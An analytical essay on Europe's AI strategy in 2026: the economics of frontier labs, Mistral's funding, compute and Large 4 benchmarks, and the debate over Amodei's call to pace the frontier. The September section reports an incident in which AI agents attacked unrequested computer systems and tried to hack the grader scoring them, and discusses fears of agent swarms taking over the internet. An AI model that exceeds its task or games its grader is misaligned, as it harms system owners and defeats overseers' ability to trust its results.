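The leader's margin is the gap between what its model is worth to the buyer and what the next-best model is worth. The margin doesn't depend on how good the models are overall, so the leader could keep a large one even if AI got better and cheaper every year, as long as buyers still valued its model much more than the next-best.

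Junestrand writes that when every serious company builds on the same models, "the models stop being the difference". He is right about competition between legal-software companies, but his point has little bearing on how much those companies have to pay the labs. All airlines can buy the same aircraft, so the aircraft gives none of them an advantage, but the airlines still have to pay whatever the manufacturers can get.

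Even in the first row of the table, the software company may not keep much of the €65. Junestrand calls legal AI crowded and well funded, and in a crowded market much of the gain goes to law firms and their clients through lower prices. Legora hopes to avoid this by knowing each firm's work better than its rivals do. Its investors evidently believe it can, since they paid about 44 times its annual recurring revenue, but they are betting on future profits.

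This matters less to von der Leyen's argument than to Junestrand's. Von der Leyen wants European manufacturers and hospitals to gain, and they gain whenever prices are low, even if no European software company gets rich. Grimm gives a precedent in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a joint essay from the week after the June order. Google earned a great deal from Europeans over twenty years, but Europeans also got to use its search engine, maps and email. Grimm sees dependence on American models as the same kind of arrangement, with larger sums at stake.

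The table also supports the best economic argument for using frontier AI instead of building it, which neither von der Leyen nor Junestrand has spelled out. A European lab that trails the leaders does badly in every row. If models are interchangeable, it sells at cost and cannot pay for training. If one lab is well ahead, that lab collects the margin and the European lab still sells at cost. Only a lab at the very front makes money from the model itself, and Europe would have to spend billions before finding out whether it could get there.

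One reply, shown in the last row, is that a better runner-up lowers what the leader can charge, from €45 to €25 in the example, which saves money for every buyer in Europe. The runner-up earns nothing from that saving, so private investors would not fund a better runner-up, which is the usual reason for governments to step in. But a second American lab or a cheap Chinese open-weight model would hold prices down just as well as a European runner-up, for as long as Europeans could get access to it.

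### What prices and capability gaps suggest

The evidence on commoditisation is mixed. Junestrand writes that a better and cheaper model has arrived every few months since 2023. Legora tests each one and sends every task to whichever model does it best. When a customer can switch like this, no supplier can raise its price much without losing work to another. Junestrand adds that his own customers get better performance at lower cost.

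Falling prices are still weaker evidence of shrinking margins than they look. They show that models of last year's quality are getting cheaper, which nobody disputes. To know whether the leaders' margins are shrinking, one would have to compare the newest model's running costs with what customers pay for it, and labs rarely publish running costs.

Grimm thinks the capability gap matters a great deal. After using Fable, Grimm found Opus 4.8 painful even on tasks where it had seemed helpful before. New models can also do things that an old one could not do in any number of attempts. Grimm's example is that GPT-4 could never have solved an Erdős problem, one of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In lawsuits, job applications or financial trading, slightly better performance can decide who wins everything. In terms of the example above, a small difference between two models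 can then be worth €40 or much more to the buyer.

Grimm also notes that the revenue Mistral had reported earlier in 2026 was less than 1% of Anthropic's by June. Comparing different months exaggerates the gap because both companies are growing fast, but a hundredfold difference would still be surprising if their products were interchangeable.

Junestrand's concession about delays also weakens the case for using frontier AI instead of building it. If models were nearly interchangeable, a European law firm could use an older one while it waited and hardly notice. Junestrand, who knows his customers, says the delay is a real disadvantage. His claim that models stop setting companies apart holds only while competitors get the same models at the same time, so it fails when Americans get them first.

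Grimm's strongest claim is that frontier AI has increasing returns, because a lab with better models uses them, and the revenue they bring in, to pull further ahead. In June, Grimm saw evidence of this in the widening gap between Google DeepMind and the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. That evidence is weaker now that Google has released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. Grimm also acknowledged that the leaders might not keep pulling ahead. Google was selling millions of chips to Anthropic instead of keeping them for DeepMind, which would be strange if a lead in models were about to become permanent. And if progress slowed, other labs, including European ones, could catch up.

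The market looks like a small group of leaders that compete hard with each other and are far ahead of Mistral. Their competition keeps prices tolerable for customers such as Legora. This is fairly good for Europe as a buyer, but bad for a European lab that wants to make its living from selling models. The situation could change quickly if one leader pulled well ahead of the others, or if the US government restricted all of them.

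### The cost of catching up

Those who favour using frontier AI instead of building it also doubt that Europe could catch up if it tried. Grimm's main example is Meta, which was set to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than the $114 billion Germany spends on defence. Meta also offered researchers pay packages of over $100 million and was still failing to catch up. Mistral's entire research budget is €1 billion a year. Europe has tried to match a US technology company before. In 2005 France and Germany set out to build their own Google, under the name Quaero. They disagreed, the Germans started a separate project called Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013.

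Meta's example shows that money is not enough. That is discouraging for anyone with less of it, but it does not mean that only the richest can succeed. Anthropic started in 2021 with far less money than Google or Meta, and by Grimm's own account it was ahead of both in June. But a leading model cost much less to train then, an advantage a European lab starting now would not have. Quaero is a better warning about government-run consortia, and about schemes like the one Domyn leads, than about Mistral, a private company with paying customers.

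Grimm also argues from economic history that poor countries have caught up with rich ones by importing foreign technology and learning to use it. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with local products, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea joined the world market and became rich.

The history is less one-sided than that. South Korea protected and subsidised its carmakers and steelmakers for decades, and Taiwan's government provided a large part of the money to found TSMC, now the world's leading chipmaker. Both countries imported technology first and then learned to build it, with state help and under pressure to export. Mensch is not asking Europe to shut out the best foreign products while it learns. The two countries' experience shows that doing so would be a mistake, but not that a country should be content to remain a customer.

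Grimm would rather see governments work on what they control. The Netherlands could loosen the planning rules that slow ASML's expansion, and Germany could restart its nuclear reactors to make electricity cheaper. Taxes, labour law and permits are also national matters. Most of this would help a European lab as much as it would help Legora, so the two camps could agree on it without settling their dispute.

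### Is low use a reason not to build?

Snabe's advice assumes that European firms use too little AI. But three weeks before the State of the Union, von der Leyen told French employers in Paris that European businesses were adopting AI at a pace similar to that of their American competitors, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). She and Snabe may both be right, since a firm can buy AI subscriptions for its staff long before it changes how they work, and productivity rises mostly when the work changes. Junestrand values legal work at roughly a trillion dollars a year worldwide, and only about 4% of that goes on software, which suggests that much of this change is still to come.

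If use of AI is low, raising it is probably the best thing European governments can do about AI in the next few years. That isn't a reason to stop building it, because the measures in the Commission's slides are mostly changes to rules and arrangements for sharing data, which cost little compared with a training run. Making it easier to test self-driving cars, for example, doesn't take chips away from Mistral. The two aims do compete for large public subsidies, and for electricity when data centre operators have to choose between training and inference.

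Low use of AI is a problem for European labs too, as Mensch complained in May, because it leaves them with less money for training. If Snabe got European companies to use more AI, Mistral's home market would grow, but the American labs would benefit too, and they would start with better models.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, raised a different objection. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not have to win the scaling race but needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to stay good at applications. Someone has to judge whether a new model is safe to use in a hospital, or work out why it fails on a factory's data, and people mostly learn to do this by training models. That is a reason to keep building serious models in Europe, though models somewhat behind the frontier would probably be enough to teach these skills.

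The biggest difficulty with the case for using American AI is that wider use would leave Europe more exposed to a loss of access. In June hardly anyone relied on Fable 5, so losing it was an inconvenience. A hospital that had reorganised its wards around an American model, as von der Leyen hopes, would lose much more. Grimm answers that a large European market gives American companies a reason to lobby against restrictions, as Nvidia has lobbied for permission to sell chips to China. Lobbying may well shorten a suspension, but Nvidia's example also shows that companies may still need permission to sell.

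Legora's approach offers more practical protection. A company that tests every new model and can send each task to several of them can drop one supplier without stopping work. If European hospitals and manufacturers did the same, a repeat of June would do them little harm. This approach would not protect them if the United States restricted all its labs at once, unless they had also tested a model from another country.

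## September 2026: calls to slow frontier AI, and Mistral's objection

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on frontier labs to slow down. Four days later, von der Leyen backed him in a speech in which she also said Europe need not develop frontier technology itself. Europeans had until then argued about having their own frontier lab mostly in terms of money and dependence, but they now also argued about whether another lab would make AI more dangerous and whether the American companies asking for caution were protecting their lead.

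### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a French-American software company. A swarm of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

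Pacing the frontier means slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wanted each frontier lab to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the lab kept its safety promises. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026), the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, though Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

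Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that other leaders agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the labs had to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely.

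Agreeing was easy because nobody had said how much slower the labs should go. Two months later, Leicht (2026) still found in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it.

### Von der Leyen takes up the phrase

On 16 September von der Leyen told the Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). Soares and Jahangir understood her to mean the leading American labs, so it was unclear whether she would invite Mistral.

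She justified this with the companies' own warnings: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." That is a weak reason for a regulator to give, since those people also sell the technology. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". The Commission could also do more than hold a meeting, because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already lets it enforce rules on the most capable general models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed her directness about the risks, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan in case nobody could show that a system would stay under human control.

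Her support for slowing down fits her advice to use frontier AI rather than build it. A hospital or factory still learning to work with last year's model loses little if the next one arrives six months late, and the delay may make the new model safer. A company trying to catch up with the leaders has much more to lose, depending on whether it has to slow down too.

### The European developers' reply

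Mistral's answer appeared in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, a Reuters report of 18 September (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position," the company said, adding that they were pushing for regulation designed to favour them. It also noted that the risks had been clear for months, which seems to imply that the timing of the calls was suspicious. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident only on 26 August, so a call for restraint in mid-September was not oddly late.

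Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said he could clearly see the leaders' self-interest in making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry thought stopping AI development was unrealistic given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI industry association, said the debate was irrelevant to European firms because they first had to catch up. He is right that few of them could slow frontier AI if they tried, but they would still suffer if somebody else's AI agents took over the internet.

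Others objected to particular parts of the plan. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI start-up, warned that "arbitrary thresholds" separating big labs from new entrants would discourage open models at or near the frontier. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted to speed up rather than slow down, but he endorsed embedded evaluators. His support for outside checks is more notable than Mistral's complaint about incumbents because his company had been caught up in the incident that alarmed Amodei.

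Forsdick (2026), in *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'*, found some support for a slowdown inside Europe too, but it came from the regional heads of Anthropic and Microsoft. They were speaking for American employers, so their support is weak evidence of what European developers thought.

### Does another lab make the race more dangerous?

Amodei wrote that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. A lab that fears being overtaken has a reason to cut its testing short. On this view, a European government that funds another frontier lab makes the race more dangerous.

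This is less convincing for a lab that is far behind. Amodei said that labs in democracies can only slow down by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. The same reasoning applies to any lab that stays outside an agreement, so the limit is the lead over the closest one. If the American leaders were six months ahead of the best Chinese lab and twelve months ahead of Mistral, they could slow down by six months, and closing Mistral would not increase that.

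Mistral would start to matter if it overtook the Chinese labs, as Mensch hopes it will, so the safety objection gets stronger the better his plan works. Even then, the EU could require Mistral to join an agreement, a power it doesn't have over the Chinese labs.

A trailing lab can also add to the danger by publishing its weights. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, and people who download one can train the safeguards out of it. If Mistral released a model as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, criminals would have it too, although defenders would by then have had some time with the earlier closed models. What Mistral publishes probably matters more for safety than whether it takes part in the race.

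Amodei is also in an awkward position to object to another lab, because he defends Anthropic's existence on the ground that not building would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) criticises a version of this reasoning, in which the people who consider themselves the good guys have to build powerful AI first. Mensch's argument is similar, though he also worries about dependence on the United States. Anyone who accepts this argument from Anthropic needs a further reason to reject it from Mistral.

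### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

There is plenty of reason to suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was reassuring American readers, but a French minister could reasonably read this as a description of what Europe would be agreeing to. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since someone can worry about a risk and also profit from the remedy.

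Whether the leaders would keep their advantage depends on who has to slow down. Suppose Mistral is a year behind and everyone is moving at the same speed.

| Who slows to half speed | Mistral's position after two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Still a year behind |
| Only the leaders | Level with them |
| Everyone, including Mistral | Only as far as the leaders are today, and two years behind at the new speed |

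A slowdown by the leading labs alone would help Mistral catch up. A limit on everyone would leave the gap in capability unchanged and double the time Mistral needs to close it. In practice, the leaders' research also helps the labs behind them, so those labs might lose some speed in either case.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down would let China catch up, while Mistral's allies feared that it would stop Europe from catching up. Both can happen if the limits apply to European labs but not Chinese ones. Amodei's plan could produce this result, because he wants frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate before any agreement with China. Mistral describes itself as a frontier company, but Amodei did not say how far behind a company can be and still count as one.

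Competition law is a further difficulty, because it exists to prevent agreements such as one between rivals to improve their products more slowly. Amodei accepted that the labs would need a waiver in the United States, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. In Europe, Article 101 of the EU treaty on competition also expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, so the Commission would have to be careful about what the labs settled at von der Leyen's meeting.

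Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, told Reuters that it is not genuine regulation if a handful of large companies define danger, choose the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. This is a good objection to the voluntary part of the September plan. Amodei had also asked for laws, but thought they would take too long to wait for. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he went further in a second essay on 30 November, writing that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

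A law would address much of Kersting's complaint, because legislators would decide what counts as dangerous. But if Congress wrote it, Europeans would have no vote on it. Mistral's suspicion of its rivals is also not a reason to keep inspectors out of its own offices, and letting them in would cost little compared with its research budget.

### Do evaluators need to build models themselves?

Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface thought von der Leyen's invitation showed that Europe wanted a role in governing frontier risks. But she cautioned that frontier expertise builds on itself, and that the ability to evaluate AI systems grows along with capabilities and talent. If she is right, a Europe that stops building frontier AI will gradually lose the people who can check American labs' safety claims.

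Taken literally, the claim that only builders can judge is false. METR does not train frontier models, and Amodei named it as the kind of evaluator he wanted inside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models without building any. Evaluators need access most, and a European lab would have done little to shorten ENISA's wait for Mythos 5.

Lemke's case is stronger on staffing. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and an evaluator in Brussels would also need a source of experienced staff. Amodei wants evaluators to examine how labs train their models as well as the finished products. Someone who has never run a large training job would find it hard to notice what was missing from the records.

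It is harder to say how close to the frontier such a lab has to be. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about today's risks. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. European researchers who only had old models would have the same problem. A lab one year behind in 2026 is much better placed, because its models can already act as agents and misbehave in ways worth studying. The lab would not need a commercially successful model for this purpose.

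### Caudron's case for leaving the race

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian author Jo Caudron responds to the Europe 2031 scenario and to the incidents of the summer. Caudron argues that Europe cannot win the race to build ever more powerful models, and that chasing third place with American chips only makes it more dependent. Caudron also argues that most citizens and companies gain nothing from the race but share its risks. Europe should instead join other countries that are not in the lead in a "marathon" towards the widest and most useful adoption of AI, in Caudron's view.

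Caudron compares frontier models to a Ferrari. Someone in charge of transport in Paris has no use for one, and does better with cargo bikes, small electric cars and good public transport. Similarly, last year's model is good enough for most of what companies and governments do, and they can often use an open-weight one.

Caudron is probably right about everyday office work. But Caudron allows that a fast car is useful in a police chase, and computer security is a constant contest of that kind, in which a defender with last year's model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with this year's. Junestrand admits that European customers suffer from getting new models late, which also suggests that the newest model is worth more in business than Caudron thinks.

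Caudron also dismisses the fear that somebody else will build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate Europe, arguing that no superpower could use such a weapon, military or economic, without bringing down the whole world order, including itself. That may be true of the most extreme uses, but smaller ones, such as the June order against Anthropic, can happen without that result. The argument also does not cover accidents. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, were not carrying out any government's strategy. If Europe left the race, it would avoid adding to these dangers but would still be exposed to them.

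### Mensch's doubt about artificial general intelligence

Mensch weighs the danger differently from Amodei partly because he expects less from the technology. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In April 2024, Mensch told The New York Times that talk of AGI was "about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI.

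Vitalik's essay contrasts two views of AI. People who expect a revolution on the scale of industrialisation tend to want everyone to share in it and worry about a small group in one country deciding who gets access, while people who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years are horrified that anyone is still building it. Mensch's case for a European lab clearly fits the first view. If AI is a very important industry, the main risk is falling behind, and a call to slow down looks like a trick by those in the lead.

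His remark is more than two years old, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He may have changed his mind about how far the technology will go, but his advice has not become more cautious. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, they heard from Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI. 观察者网 reported that Mensch told them Europe needed speed, money and strong coordination between member states.

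However, Amodei's warning could be right even if nobody ever builds AGI. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not generally intelligent in Mensch's sense, and a swarm could do serious damage just by being better than they were at breaking into computers. Mensch can believe that nobody will build a godlike machine and still accept that his own models need outside testing before he publishes their weights. European governments could make such testing a condition of their support for Mistral.

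## September and October 2026: what Mistral can afford to build

Some people who don't share Junestrand's commercial interest in legal software also think a European frontier lab is unrealistic. In May, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) wrote in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* that Europe couldn't compete at the frontier because of the capital, energy and research it takes. Mistral raised a record sum in September and announced its largest model in October, so there are now figures to check this against. Mistral can probably pay for a training run as large as those behind most current Claude models, but it can't pay for everything else that a leading lab does.

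### The September funding round

On 8 September Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of around €21 billion ($24 billion). Mistral called it the biggest equity round by a privately owned European technology firm (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). The valuation had nearly doubled in twelve months (The Next Web, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

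Samsung Electronics led the round together with existing investor PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Eight days before von der Leyen's speech to the Parliament, the fund bought a share in the European company trying hardest to build frontier models.

Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that he expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by December. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the coding software company Kilo, puts the figure for early 2026 at just over $400 million. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income scaled up to a full year, so a company that reaches $1 billion in December has earned much less than that over the year. In May, Mensch had hoped for €1 billion in revenue.

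The American labs are far larger. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in September, forty times Mistral's valuation, and OpenAI at $852 billion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

The higher a company's valuation, the more it can raise by selling a given share of itself. Mistral sold about a seventh of itself for €3 billion. At its September valuation, Anthropic could in theory have raised about $138 billion by selling the same fraction.

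The Chinese labs' finances are harder to compare with Mistral's than their models are. DeepSeek publishes little about its finances, and Alibaba and Xiaomi develop their models inside much bigger companies.

### Data centres in France and Sweden

In March Mistral also took on its first debt, €722 million, to pay for data centres with Nvidia chips. Best Practice AI's *What is the recent moves by Mistral to raise finance?* lists seven lenders, among them the French state bank Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and HSBC. Kilo dates the opening of the first site, near Paris, to around June 2026. A second, in Sweden, is due in 2027 under a €1.2 billion deal with the data centre company EcoDataCenter. Mistral wants 200 megawatts in total by 2027. In his October essay, Mensch wrote that Mistral would increase its compute sixfold over the next year and raise more capital, as Constantin reported.

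By Mensch's rules of thumb from the May hearing, each chip needs two kilowatts and each gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years. At those rates, 200 megawatts is enough for about 100,000 chips and costs $10 billion, or $2 billion a year, which is twice the annual revenue Mistral expects to reach in December. By the same rules, a full data centre of that size would bring in $4 billion a year and leave $2 billion for research. Mistral therefore has to roughly quadruple its revenue by the time the chips are running. This is ambitious but possible, since the company is on course to multiply its revenue by two and a half in 2026.

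In July Microsoft became a large customer, agreeing to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. This means an American company is paying for part of Europe's alternative to American companies. The deal makes the buildings much easier to finance, but Mistral can't train its models on any chips that Microsoft uses.

Mistral also plans a much larger project, a campus near Paris, with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati state fund MGX. Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe’s Last Chance* puts the budget at around €8.5 billion and the final size at 1.4 gigawatts in 2030. By Mensch's rule, 1.4 gigawatts costs $70 billion over five years, so the partners have announced only a small part of what they would need.

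### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, and Mensch presented it as an answer to people who say Europe cannot compete. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them per token. As Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, part of the model consists of 128 separate blocks called experts, and for each token the model selects four of them, plus one that it always uses. This mixture-of-experts design gives the model the capacity of a very large network, with arithmetic per token close to that of a much smaller one.

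Anyone running Large 4 still has to keep all its parameters in memory. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, more than any single chip holds, so a customer who wants to run the model on their own hardware needs several expensive chips. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) calls the cost of inference the model's biggest weakness. Mistral charges customers who use the model on its servers $0.70 per million tokens they send and $2.10 per million the model generates, less than the €1 and €3 that Mensch had quoted in May for another model.

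Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds the chip count to 4,000 and says the training took roughly two months. The previous model, Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 older chips. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300.

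Mistral then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, the training on practical tasks that Mensch had described to French lawmakers. On 29 October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights were available for download. The licence lets companies use and modify them but not sell the model as a service without Mistral's agreement. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the intended buyers as businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

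### How it compares with American and Chinese models

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score, the Intelligence Index. The Large 4 preview scored 38 in early October. It ranked 64th of 225 models, one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) called it the best model from outside the United States and China, though it trailed open models from four Chinese companies.

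On 27 October the firm introduced a harder version of the index, and the preview's score fell to 25. The version whose weights Mistral released two days later scored 26, and Maier lists it tenth of the 23 models compared.

| Model | Developer | Weights at the end of October | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | 57 |
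| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | promised | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | open | 26 |

Large 4 was 32 points behind the leader, 20 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 behind the best Chinese models whose weights people could already download. It scored 10 points lower than Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of Anthropic's current models. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, where it does the least reasoning before it answers.

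The change of index made the gap much wider. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) notes that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses questions or answers that the testers keep private. Developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes by accident, and the scores then overstate how well the models handle new problems. But Artificial Analysis also added scientific research tasks, on which most open-weight models scored under 10%. The fall therefore shows that the preview's score of 38 was flattering, but not that Mistral trained for the old tests.

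Mistral does better in coding, which it has concentrated on. It reports that Large 4 scored 48% on one index of coding agents, level with GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens per task. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time, but to Opus 5.5's only 22% of the time.

Some of Mistral's other claims depend on which results one compares. It says Large 4 leads open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of real programming work, with 19.7% against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis measured 28% for the latest version of the DeepSeek model at its highest effort setting. The two DeepSeek scores probably come from different settings, but a lead of 0.4 points means little when settings can change a score by almost nine points.

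Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a cybersecurity test in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because, as Mistral itself says, they refuse the task. Their refusals make the test a poor measure of which model is most skilled, but a security team that needs this work done can use Large 4 and not the other two. On the wider index that includes this test, Large 4 scored 51%, below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo model at 56%.

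Points can't be converted exactly into months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and looks up how long ago closed models first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Amazon's new open-weight model Ergo was 177. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found an average delay of just under five months across 18 tests, with hardly any change over time. On the main index alone, the gap had been shrinking, and Dborin's trend line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe that projection, and Raschka still found a gap of three months on that date.

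Large 4 scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so it must be more than three months behind the closed frontier. A fair guess is six months to a year, which is close enough for many uses.

### What a large training run costs

Outsiders often assume that Mistral is behind because it cannot afford a big enough training run. The cost of a run depends on how many arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10^26 operations, on chips that each deliver an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, takes about 69 million chip-hours. The effective speed is well below the data-sheet speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

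- 10^26 operations at 4 × 10^14 a second take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- 30,000 chips working together finish this in about 2,300 hours, or 96 days.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the bill is about $140 million.

That is about €120 million, or 4% of what Mistral raised in September.

Large 4 cost far less. If 3,800 chips ran for 60 days, they used about 5.5 million chip-hours. At the speed in the example, that comes to 8 × 10^24 operations. Mistral's chips are newer and may be two or three times as fast, which would make the total about 2 × 10^25. Mistral therefore used between a thirteenth and a fifth of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour the run cost $11 million, or perhaps twice that at the higher price of newer chips, which is still less than Meta has offered individual researchers.

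The same chips would take more than two years to do 10^26 operations at the slower speed, or about ten months at the faster one. With six times as many chips, Mistral could finish in about four months or under two, respectively. So if it carries out its plan and reserves the new chips for training, it could do a run of this size in 2027.

To train with 10^26 operations, Mistral would also have to build a model with more active parameters or spend much of the compute on reinforcement learning. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token of data. With 49 billion active parameters, 10^26 operations would mean 340 trillion tokens, several times what developers have usually reported using. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models are coming.

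### What the $140 million leaves out

The example assumes that a lab can rent 30,000 connected chips for just 96 days. In practice, a lab that wants that many chips in one place usually has to build the data centre or sign a lease lasting several years. At two kilowatts per chip, 30,000 chips draw 60 megawatts, which by Mensch's rule costs $3 billion over five years, nearly all of the September round. The training run would use the chips for about three of those 60 months, and the lab would have to fill the rest with other research or paying customers.

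Researchers also train many smaller models before the final run to find out which designs and data mixtures work. Some runs fail and have to start again. If these smaller models and failed runs took three times as much compute as the final run (an invented figure, since labs rarely publish the real one), the total cost would rise from $140 million to $560 million.

The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning in October raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, from 28% to 41%. This stage is expensive because the model has to attempt each task many times before the developers can tell which attempts were good. Lample expected further training to bring more improvement, so Mistral had apparently stopped because of the release date.

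The lab then has to pay its staff and run the model for its customers. Mistral's research budget of €1 billion a year could cover one program of this size, but not several at once. A leading lab tries many ideas in parallel because most of them fail.

### Kaplan's figure, and what it means for Mistral

The example uses 10^26 operations because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that Anthropic had used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high.

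If Anthropic can advance the frontier with a training run that costs perhaps $140 million, then Mistral, with €3 billion, can afford one too. Training a competitive model would not in itself take the hundreds of billions that some people say Europe would need for it.

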